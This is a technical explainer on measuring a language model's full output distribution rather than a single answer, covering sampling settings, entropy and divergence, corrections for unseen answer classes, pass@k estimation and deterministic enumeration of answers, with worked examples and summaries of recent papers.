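# Measuring a language model's output distribution rather than its single best answer

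## What an output distribution is and what a single answer hides

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A chatbot asked for a metaphor for time returns one metaphor, but its model also gave some probability to many others, and the same request may well produce a different one next time. The *output distribution* for a prompt is the set of probabilities of all possible complete answers, under stated settings. An evaluation that collects one answer per prompt is based on only one of those possible answers.

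A single answer is sometimes enough. For example, it is good evidence of whether a model can state the boiling point of water. But it is almost no evidence of whether the model can simulate rolling a fair die, or whether a thousand students who ask for essay ideas will all get the same three.

### From tokens to complete answers

Models work in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary holds on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. At each step the network processes the prompt $x$ and the tokens generated so far, and computes one score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. These scores, known as logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

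$$p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure until it draws a special token that marks the end. Each draw depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a complete answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

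An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18, their product. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. If every token in a 200-token answer had probability 0.9, that exact answer would come up less than once in a billion draws on average. There are also too many possible answers to write the distribution out in full, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of just ten tokens. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, call the calculation intractable in most situations. Testers can instead draw samples, or read off the probabilities of particular answers where the provider exposes them.

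The *mode* is the most probable complete answer, and even that can be hard to find. The usual shortcut, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose a model opens with "Time" with probability 0.6 and with "A" with probability 0.4. Six equally likely endings can follow "Time", so each of those answers has probability 0.1. Only one ending can follow "A", so that answer has probability 0.4 and is the mode. Greedy decoding picks "Time" and produces an answer a quarter as likely as the mode.

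A high probability also doesn't mean that an answer is true. Aboulalaâ describes the distribution that training tries to approximate as the relative frequency of each sequence in the language, and concludes, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct." That reading fits a *base model*, one trained only to predict text. Companies mostly release *post-trained* models, which are trained further on examples of instructions and good replies, on human preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. After that, a probability no longer estimates how common a sentence is, because it also reflects what the extra training rewarded. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that post-training cut the effective number of next tokens open to a model by a factor of roughly two to five. A base model and its chat version therefore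 need separate measurements, even when they share a name.

### What temperature and top-p do

Before drawing a token, the program usually adjusts the probabilities. *Temperature* is a number $\tau$ that divides every logit before the softmax. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. Values below 1 shift probability toward the tokens that were already likely, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

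*Top-p* sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, cuts off the distribution's low-probability tail by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose cumulative probability exceeds a threshold $p$, then rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p based on the observation that most of the probability at each step sits in a "nucleus" of between one and a thousand candidates. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains, unrealistic continuations always get some probability, and sampling from them can make text incoherent.

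Take a model that has just produced "Time is a" and, to keep the arithmetic small, has only four possible next words:

| Setting | river | thief | weaver | sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

The model's weights are the same in every row, but the distributions differ considerably. With top-p at 0.9, the sandwich can't be sampled, though its probability is 5% in the model's unmodified distribution. Anyone using that setting to measure how often a model produces something strange would wrongly estimate the rate as zero.

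Welleck and colleagues' notation separates the model's distribution from the *generation distribution*, which depends on the input, the model and extra parameters such as temperature. Anyone who samples answers is measuring the generation distribution, so they are testing a model together with a prompt and decoding settings. A result that leaves out any of these is incomplete.

Testers often cannot control the sampling settings of commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Claude Opus 5. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and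 colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model-as-service" for the combination of weights, training, default settings and hidden instructions that people actually interact with. Measurements of such a service therefore reflect the provider's choices, including any that the tester doesn't know about.

Reasoning models generate working, often hidden, before the visible answer. The probability of a visible answer is then a sum over every line of working that could have led to it, and the amount of reasoning is another setting to report. A temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. Haase and colleagues point out that parallel processing and the batching of requests on the provider's hardware still introduce small differences.

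### Entropy, effective number and distance

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times for a metaphor for time and sorts the answers by meaning. Time is a river in five answers, which vary in wording. It is a weaver in two, and a thief, a sculptor and a loan in one each. Answers with the same meaning form a *meaning class*, however they are phrased. The observed frequencies of the five classes here are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

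*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the class of the next answer is. Give an answer of probability $p$ a surprise of $-\ln p$, so that certain answers score zero and rare ones score high, and take the average:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The surprise is 0.69 nats for a river, 1.61 for a weaver, and 2.30 for each answer that appeared only once. The average of these values, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is the entropy, 1.36 nats. The entropy would have been zero if all ten answers had been rivers, and 1.61 nats if the five classes had been equally common.

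Few people have a feel for nats, so it helps to convert the entropy to an *effective number*, $e^H$, which is about 3.9 here. This is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy; Yang and colleagues compare it to the size of an equivalent fair die. The tester saw five classes, but the river's share is so large that the result is only as unpredictable as a choice among roughly four. Both figures describe only the ten answers collected, so they don't reflect any metaphor the model could have produced but didn't.

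A test that recorded only the most common answer would record "river" and miss the other answers. A single random draw would be no more informative, because half the time it would also be a river, and otherwise it would be some other class, with no sign that rivers are the most common.

Entropy takes no account of which answers are common, only of how evenly they spread. To compare a distribution $P$ with another distribution $Q$ one needs a distance. *Total variation distance* adds up the differences and halves the sum:

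$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the tester wants all five classes to appear equally often. This target only illustrates the arithmetic, since there is no reason metaphors for time should be uniform. The distance is then 0.3, because the river class has 0.3 too much probability and the three single classes are each 0.1 short.

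The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures something closer to surprise:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average extra surprise of someone who expects answers distributed as $Q$ when they really come from $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. From the sampled metaphors to the uniform target it is 0.25 nats, and in the other direction it is 0.23. The difference can be much larger when the sample is missing a class. If the target also includes a sixth class, such as time as a fire, that never appeared in the ten answers, total variation rises modestly to 0.37. The divergence from target to sample becomes infinite, because the target gives positive probability to an answer whose frequency in the sample is zero. This happens very often with small samples, so a paper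 that reports a KL divergence has to state its direction and how zeros were handled.

The direction of the divergence also matters in training. Aboulalaâ shows that standard training on text amounts to minimizing the divergence from the data to the model. This objective heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to text that occurs in the data. It only indirectly penalizes giving probability to text that never occurs, because that leaves less probability for text that does. Aboulalaâ connects this asymmetry to models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods.

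### Four questions about one distribution

"How good is the distribution?" has no single answer, because there are at least four separate things one might want to know.

*Breadth* is how many different answers the model gives with appreciable probability. Entropy and the effective number measure it directly. Both can be computed without knowing the right distribution, but it's hard to call 3.9 high or low without a comparison, such as the number for a group of people given the same request.

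A model's output frequencies can be compared with a target, which has to come from outside the model. The target might be one sixth for each face of a die, or the share of a population that gave each answer in a survey. A model can have exactly the right breadth and still match the target badly. If 90% of a population answers yes and 10% answers no, a model that answers no 90% of the time and yes the other 10% has the same entropy as the population, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.8.

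If a model is asked the same factual question ten times, its answers may agree or scatter. Scatter is a useful warning sign if scattered answers tend to be wrong and unanimous ones tend to be right. Checking this requires many questions with known answers, and the check makes no sense for requests like "write a metaphor", which have no single correct answer.

If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a hundred thousand requests, they will not appear in ten samples, and most likely not in a thousand. The effective number won't reveal the problem either, since an answer this rare adds almost nothing to the entropy.

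Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers, most of them doctoral students, about how they judge a model's answers on open-ended tasks. The interviewees cared about the typical output, the spread and the outliers, which were rare but important for safety. One wanted the distribution to match "the output of actual people". They had no shared way to measure any of this. One had seen many stories with different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked whether that counts as similar. She had once recruited her husband to help run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to find unusual behavior.

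### What one answer leaves out

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, a benchmark for varied answers, examined 67 benchmark papers from COLM 2024 and ICLR 2025 and found that over 90% scored a single or best generation. A model could therefore lose most of its variety without changing its score on most of those benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "mode-seeking" and argue that it gives developers a reason to improve the most likely answer and neglect the rest. The count covers only two conferences in one period, and scoring one answer may be defensible for a benchmark of arithmetic problems.

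Reif and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, and it named most of the characters Elara. Any one of the biographies would have looked inventive, because the repetition is visible only when you compare them.

One answer is also a noisy basis for comparing models. Haase and colleagues gave twelve models ten versions of a standard creativity task, thinking of uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses for each combination of model and prompt. They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the model, from the prompt, and from resampling the same model with the same prompt. For originality, the model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36%, and resampling for about 11%. For fluency, the number of ideas in a response, the model accounted for 51%, the prompt for 4%, and resampling for 34%.

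If the variation is approximately normal and about equally large for every model, these shares imply that comparing two models on one response each to a single prompt will put them in the wrong order roughly one time in five on fluency and one time in seven on originality. Averaging over hundreds of test items would greatly reduce this error, so it matters much less for a large benchmark than for someone who tries two prompts once each and keeps the better one. Adding items does not help, however, when the ranking depends on the decoding settings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that the order of models can change between deterministic and random decoding, and recommends that researchers report which they used.

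### When variation is wanted

Whether 3.9 effective metaphors is a good result depends on what the answers are for. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by aim into four contexts. In the *interactional* context, the aim is to be useful and engaging, and variation is mostly welcome. In the *epistemic* context, the aim is factual correctness and sound reasoning, and variation counts as error. In the *societal* context, the aim is fair representation, and sameness is a failure because a model that always describes the majority leaves everyone else out. In the *safety* context, the aim is consistency, so a refusal should hold however someone rephrases the request.

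Brainstorming belongs to the interactional context. A person brainstorming wants variety, because a repeated idea doesn't help them. By contrast, a factual question such as "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, so any answer with a different meaning is wrong. If the counts 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 had come from that question, a reader could tell that at least half of the ten answers were false without knowing the capital of France.

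Low scatter doesn't mean the answers are correct. A model that gives the same false date every time has an entropy of zero. Dhingra's framework explains why scatter is bad in a factual lookup, but the user also wants the answer to be right. Dhingra notes that programs can be written in quite different ways as long as they all compute the same correct result, so the harm comes from variation between meaning classes, not from differences of wording within a class.

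Many requests belong to several contexts at once. Dhingra's example is a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should give the same facts about drug interactions and avoid dangerous doses, but the range of treatments should be wide. A single entropy for the whole answer would mix these together. Dhingra offers no rule for settling such conflicts and does not claim that the four contexts are exhaustive. The framework is an argument about how to read measurements, and Dhingra does not report any.

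There are also requests where people could reasonably disagree about which context applies. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o kept recommending the same Toyota when asked for the best car to buy in 2023. One person asked five times would also repeat themselves, but a crowd would name many cars. The same narrow distribution therefore looks steady if the model is acting as a single adviser, but seriously incomplete if it is standing in for the public. Zhang and colleagues leave open which role a language model should have.

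## How many samples are needed, and what they leave unseen

The ten metaphors for time fell into five meaning classes, with an entropy of 1.36 nats and an effective number of 3.9. All three figures are probably lower than the model's true values, because ten answers are unlikely to include every class it can produce. A class that the model produces 5% of the time is missing from 60% of samples of ten. A tester needs 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

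### Why the observed entropy is too low

The *plug-in* estimate of entropy uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. Although each frequency is right on average, the entropy estimate isn't. For example, the true entropy of a fair coin toss is 0.69 nats. If the coin is tossed twice, half the time the two tosses agree and the plug-in estimate is zero, and the other half it is 0.69. The estimate averages 0.35, half the true value, even though the frequency of heads averages one half.

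Entropy calculated from sample frequencies is too low on average, though it can be too high in a particular sample. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) explains this with Jensen's inequality. Sample frequencies vary around the true probabilities, and because entropy is a concave function, the average entropy of those samples can't be higher than the true entropy.

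Unseen classes are a large part of the problem. The estimate gives them zero probability and divides all of it among the classes that appeared. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a formula for the average frequency of a class with probability $p$ across the samples of $n$ answers that include it: $p/(1-(1-p)^n)$. For a class with a probability of 5% and samples of ten answers, that average is about 12.5%, or two and a half times the true probability.

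Comparing two models doesn't cancel out the bias, because it is larger for broad distributions than for narrow ones. Ten answers from each model will tend to understate the difference between them. The bias also shrinks as the sample grows, so an entropy estimated from ten answers isn't comparable to one estimated from a hundred. Arora and colleagues found that the bias had inflated a published association between the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns and the adjectives people use for them, which was measured using the difference between two entropies. When they repeated the study with a better estimator, the association fell from 20% of its maximum possible value to 11% in Italian, and from 28% to 14% in Portuguese. It was still statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

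The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, adds $(K-1)/2n$ to the plug-in entropy, where $K$ is the number of classes. Setting $K$ to 5, the number of observed classes, raises the entropy estimate for the metaphors from 1.36 to 1.56 nats. But $K$ should be the true number of classes, which the tester doesn't know.

### Estimating the missing share

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the classes that are absent from a sample. What remains is the sample's *coverage*, here meaning the share of the model's probability mass that belongs to classes already seen. The Good–Turing method estimates it from the number of classes that appeared exactly once, $f_1$:

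$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This works because we can treat each of the ten answers as a new draw and compare it with the other nine. An answer's class is missing from the other nine only if it occurred once in the sample. The thief, the sculptor and the loan each occurred once, so the missing mass is about 0.3 and the coverage about 0.7. The next metaphor therefore has roughly a 30% chance of belonging to a new class.

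This estimates the missing mass after nine answers rather than ten, so it is slightly too high, by at most $1/n$ on average. Noise is a bigger concern. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a result that the worst-case mean squared error is at least about $0.608/n$ in large samples. If that held at ten answers, the typical error in the worst case would be about 0.25, nearly as large as the estimate of 0.3.

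Dividing the $k$ observed classes by the coverage gives an estimate of the total number of classes:

$$\hat S = \frac{k}{\hat C} = \frac{kn}{n-f_1} = \frac{5 \times 10}{7} \approx 7.1$$

This assumes that unseen classes are about as probable, on average, as seen ones. They are usually rarer, so there are probably more of them. If the missing 0.3 consisted of classes with a probability of 0.01 each, there would be thirty unseen classes rather than two.

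The Chao–Shen estimator corrects the entropy in two steps. It multiplies every observed frequency $\hat p_i$ by the coverage, which makes room for the unseen classes. Then it divides each class's contribution to the entropy by the estimated probability that the class would appear in the sample at all, so that each rare class that did turn up also stands in for similar ones that didn't:

$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

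The river's frequency falls from 0.5 to 0.35. A class with that probability almost always appears in a sample of ten answers, so the second step barely changes its contribution. The thief's frequency falls to 0.07. A class with that probability appears in only 52% of such samples, so the second step nearly doubles its contribution, from 0.19 to 0.36 nats.

| | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
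| Share of probability mass seen | 1 (assumed) | 0.7 |
| Number of classes | 5 | 7.1 |
| Entropy, in nats | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| Effective number | 3.9 | 6.1 |

The correction raises the effective number by more than half without any new answers, because three classes occurred once each. If the thief had come up twice and the loan not at all, the estimated coverage would have been 0.9.

All three formulas depend on $f_1$ and break down at both extremes. If no class occurs exactly once, the estimated coverage is 1 and the class count stays at the observed number. Ten rivers in a row would give an estimated entropy of zero, but a model that gives some other metaphor a quarter of the time would still produce that result in about 6% of ten-answer samples. If every answer belongs to a different class, the estimated coverage is zero, the class count requires division by zero, and Chao–Shen is undefined.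 Arora and colleagues avoid this by setting $f_1$ to $n-1$. For ten different answers, that convention gives an entropy of 4.8 nats and an effective number of about 120. These values come almost entirely from the convention, since we know only that no class repeated. Samples without repeats are common in creative tasks, and the tester would do better to draw more answers.

### Ten answers judged against a hundred

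McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested these corrections on language models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. "Semantic alphabet size" is their term for the number of meaning classes a model can produce for a prompt. They sampled answers from five post-trained Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, at temperature 1 with no top-p or top-k cut-off. The questions came from HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, two general question sets; BioASQ, a biomedical one; and POTATO, a set of 131 questions they built so that each has more than one correct answer. A separate language model grouped the answers by meaning. They then measured how close an entropy estimated from ten answers came to one based on a hundred.

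McCabe and colleagues also proposed a hybrid estimator to deal with the two extremes. It adds a second way of counting classes, which treats the answers as points in a network and links them according to how strongly each one implies the others. If the answers form groups with no links between them, the count equals the number of groups. Partial links between groups can make the count a fraction. The hybrid takes the larger of the network count and the Good–Turing count, except when every answer is in its own class, where it uses the network count alone. The number of observed classes divided by the hybrid count then replaces the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.

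The table gives the mean squared error against the hundred-answer reference, averaged over the five models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets.

| Question set | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 (0.09–0.68) | 0.39 (0.08–0.56) | 0.32 (0.06–0.45) |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 (0.18–1.43) | 0.61 (0.15–0.91) | 0.50 (0.12–0.75) |
| POTATO | 1.00 (0.35–1.91) | 0.72 (0.29–1.58) | 0.47 (0.24–0.73) |
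| BioASQ | 1.79 (1.64–2.04) | 1.08 (0.96–1.31) | 0.77 (0.69–0.83) |

The estimators ranked in the same order for all twenty combinations of model and question set, with the hybrid best and the plug-in worst. But even the hybrid's errors are large. If the entropies are in nats, a mean squared error of 0.77 corresponds to a typical error of 0.88 nats, which puts the effective number off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 3.8 for the plug-in on the same questions.

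The reference is also an estimate. It weights the classes by the model's own token probabilities, but it includes only classes that appeared in the hundred answers, so it too is too low on average. For example, one POTATO question asks for a piece by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred, so a hundred answers can't include them all. McCabe and colleagues defend using a hundred answers by showing that the information gained from each further batch of ten levels off well before the hundredth. This is good evidence that the frequencies of the common classes have settled, but weaker evidence about a long tail of rare classes, since each would add very little to any batch. If the true entropies are higher than the reference, the plug-in estimates are even further off than the table suggests.

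The correction can also overshoot. For three POTATO questions, the largest Gemma model gave only two classes of answer in a hundred draws. One class was very rare, but both appeared by chance within the first ten draws. The hybrid estimate was about ten times the reference because a rare class that appears early looks like evidence of a long tail.

McCabe and colleagues then tested how well eleven scores, all based on the same kind of sampling, flagged questions that the model answered wrongly, which is the main use of semantic entropy. They compared each pair of scores by how often a wrongly answered question scored higher than a correctly answered one, and combined the comparisons into a ranking with 95% intervals. The network count ranked between first and third, the hybrid class count between first and fourth, and the hybrid entropy fourth or fifth. The plain class count, the Good–Turing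 count, plug-in entropy and Chao–Shen entropy all ranked between seventh and eleventh. So counting classes can work as well as much more complicated scores, but the Good–Turing correction doesn't seem to be the reason, since the Good–Turing count alone did no better than plain counting. The more likely reason is that the network count also accounts for how close the answers are in meaning.

### Smaller budgets

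Two methods from 2026 try to get more out of very few answers. McCabe and Huang's SENECA replaces the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass with a self-consistent one. It starts with a guess at the missing mass, shrinks the observed frequencies to make room for it, and spreads the guessed mass evenly over an estimated number of unseen classes. From this reconstructed distribution, it calculates how much mass a new sample of the same size would miss on average, and it adjusts the guess until the two agree. For the ten metaphors, assuming two unseen classes, this gives a missing mass of about 0.20, compared with Good–Turing's 0.30. The entropy barely changes, from 1.81 to 1.80 nats.

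SENECA helps most when there are more classes than answers. McCabe and Huang drew samples of ten from 72 simulated distributions with known entropy and between 2 and 50 classes. In the distributions with more than ten classes, the typical error averaged about 1.18 nats for the plug-in estimate, 0.69 for Chao–Shen and 0.52 for SENECA. With ten classes or fewer, Chao–Shen and SENECA had nearly equal errors of 0.28 to 0.29 nats. These simulations are better evidence about accuracy than any comparison with a hundred-answer reference, though real answers may not follow the simulated distributions.

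The soft-hybrid estimator in *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of classes by combining a version of Good–Turing that also counts classes seen twice with a smoother version of the network count. It gives the network count more weight when coverage is low. With five answers, its average error against a hundred-answer reference was 2.86 classes, compared with 3.52 for the earlier hybrid and 4.18 for plain counting. With ten answers, it was only slightly better than the earlier hybrid, at 3.01 compared with 3.06. Plain counting needed 25 answers to reach an error of 2.66, so using the soft-hybrid estimator with five answers reduces error about as much as adding fifteen to twenty answers to plain counting. Pan and colleagues drew their small samples from the same hundred answers that served as the reference, so part of the improvement with larger samples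 is automatic.

Neither method much improved the detection of wrong answers. Pan and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. With five answers, their estimator scored 0.694 and the earlier hybrid entropy 0.693. With ten, plug-in entropy scored higher than both, at 0.705. In McCabe and Huang's test, SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected entropies differed by at most about 0.0006 on the same measure. A detector only has to rank questions correctly, which is still possible when the entropy is too low for every question. The correction matters more to someone who reports the effective number itself.

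### The chance of at least one correct answer

When a program can check answers, as with code that must pass tests, testers often measure *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Like entropy, this formula is concave, so substituting the observed success rate for $p$ gives an estimate that is too low on average.

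There is an exact remedy. Suppose a tester has drawn $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of these answers, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those choices contain no correct one. The share of choices with at least one correct answer is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Any $k$ of the $n$ independent answers are also independent, so each subset of $k$ answers contains a correct one with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. The fraction of subsets that contain a correct answer has the same expected value, so it is an unbiased estimate. With ten answers, two of them correct, and $k=5$, the estimate is $1-56/252 = 0.778$. Substituting the observed rate of 20% for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.672.

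If the model's true rate is 20%, the plug-in estimate of 0.672 is exactly right for this batch and the unbiased estimate of 0.778 is too high. But the tester doesn't know the true rate, and other batches of ten from the same model would contain different numbers of correct answers, such as zero, one or four. Over all such batches, the unbiased estimate averages 0.672 and the plug-in estimate averages 0.594.

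Ten samples are a weak basis for estimating either the success rate or pass@5. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally plausible beforehand, and reporting an interval. For two successes in ten, the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.52 for the success rate and from about 0.27 to 0.97 for pass@5.

The estimate gets noisier as $k$ approaches $n$. With ten answers and a true rate of 20%, its standard deviation is 0.13 at $k=1$ and 0.31 at $k=10$, where the estimate can only be zero or one. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of two to four times as many answers as $k$, and argues that averaging over many problems then makes the result stable enough. Twice $k$ is not enough for a single problem. In the example above, the standard deviation is still 0.29 at $k=5$.

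More answers per problem also have limited value for an average over a benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in the average success rate. One is chance variation between attempts at the same task. The other is variation in difficulty between tasks, which matters when the benchmark stands in for a wider population of tasks. With $M$ tasks and $n$ attempts at each, the variance of the average is

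$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}\right)$$

More attempts per task reduce the error from variation between attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks. In one example, the success rate is 20% on three quarters of the tasks and 80% on the rest. With 100 such tasks attempted once each, the standard error of the average is 4.8 percentage points. Ten attempts at each task reduce it to 2.9, and no number of attempts can bring it below 2.6. Using the same 1,000 attempts on 1,000 different tasks would reduce it to 1.5. Adding tasks is therefore the better way to estimate the average, but measuring the distribution for one prompt requires sampling that prompt repeatedly.

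### Rare successes and reliable ones

Pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It is useful when a checker can pick out the correct answer, because one success is then enough, but it is a poor guide to what a user who asks once will get. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of success on every problem, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At ten attempts, A's pass@k is 0.999 and B's is still 0.5. On pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed, A scores 0.001 and B scores 0.5 at ten attempts.

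Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least $\tau$. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds $\tau$, with weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. The weights are equal at $k=1$, but at $k=100$ half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.7%, so pass@100 mostly reflects whether a model ever succeeds.

When answers are short, occasional success may be luck. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Someone guessing uniformly among them would have a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. After further training by reinforcement learning, versions of the same model had lower pass@k at large $k$ on a harder split of these problems. But they were far more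 reliable. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, the original model succeeded at least 80% of the time on 1.1% of problems, while a version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, did so on 12.0%. A fall in pass@k after training can therefore come from losing lucky guesses or from losing real solutions, and pass@k alone can't distinguish the two. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve from $k=1$ to $k=256$, because pass@k can rise at one end while falling at the other.

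The choice of $k$ also affects rankings. Hariri and colleagues ran eleven models 80 times on each problem in four mathematics competitions. They checked how many attempts a ranking needed before it consistently matched the reference ranking, which used average accuracy over all 80. On two of the competitions, rankings by average accuracy needed about 27 and 44 attempts, and rankings by pass@k needed about 49 and 70. On the other two, the pass@k rankings often never matched the reference consistently. Some of this disagreement may arise because pass@k measures something different from average accuracy.

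The combinatorial formula requires at least $k$ answers to each problem. A company that wants to know the chance of success within a thousand attempts, but can sample only ten, has to extrapolate. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that putting the average success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an upper bound when problems differ in difficulty. For model B, this estimate is 0.999 at ten attempts, but the true value is 0.5, because easy problems raise the average without making the hard ones easier to solve.

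Forecasts at large $k$ depend on the problems with no successes so far. Ten attempts often can't distinguish a problem with a 5% success rate, which has no successes 60% of the time, from one with a 0.01% rate, which almost always has none. Over a thousand attempts, the model is nearly certain to solve the first problem at least once and has about a 10% chance of solving the second. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, to the success rates across all problems, so that problems with a few successes help to estimate how hard the others are. The method also makes more attempts at the problems with the fewest successes.

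Kazdan and colleagues tested their forecasting method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, against the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. Across the models and datasets, its forecasts were closer to those results than the older methods' forecasts were. The usual approach, which fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. But the new method depends on the beta distribution having the right shape near zero, where there is the least data. Kazdan and colleagues show that if the shape is wrong, the forecast may not converge to the true value even with unlimited attempts. They also could not check success rates below about one in 10,000. Their method assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to someone who learns from each failure and changes the prompt.

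### Exploring the tree without random draws

Random sampling is wasteful when a model is confident, because it keeps returning the same answers. A tester with access to token probabilities can list different answers systematically. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) treats generation as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. A cut-off such as top-p removes the improbable branches. The paper's method, Distinct Leaf Enumeration, first generates one answer greedily and records the branches it did not take. It then returns to the recorded branch whose path from the start has the highest probability, completes that answer greedily, and repeats.

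In the earlier example, six answers beginning with "Time" had probability 0.1 each, and one beginning with "A" had 0.4. The method first finds one of the "Time" answers. The most probable alternative is "A", so the second answer it finds is the mode. These two answers cover half the probability mass, while two random draws would cover 37% on average. After seven steps, the method has listed all seven answers, while seven random draws would cover 70% of the probability mass on average.

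Coverage here is the total probability of the distinct answers found, under the distribution that remains after the cut-off. Each answer's probability is known, so the missing mass is one minus the coverage and needs no Good–Turing estimate. Li and colleagues compared eight enumerated answers with eight random ones, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a cut-off that removed tokens with a probability below 5%. At least one program passed the tests on 52% of coding problems with enumeration and 48% with random sampling. On school mathematics, a majority vote among the eight answers was right 44% of the time with enumeration and 41% with random sampling.

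Unlike a random sample, the list contains each answer only once, so counting the answers would give a river and a loan the same frequency. To recover frequencies, the tester has to weight each answer by its probability and add up the weights within each meaning class. This works for short answers. For long ones, even the few hundred most probable wordings may hold a negligible share of the total probability, and a random sample will give a better picture of the classes. The cut-off also removes unusual answers before the search starts. Li and colleagues suggest that future work could enumerate the most probable branches and sample at random from the rest.

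## Counting answers that differ in a way that matters

Every figure so far, from the five classes of metaphor to the estimated missing mass, depended on someone deciding which answers count as the same. A different decision can change the result as much as any correction for sample size. The easiest approach is to have a program compare the words and ignore their meaning.

### Comparing words

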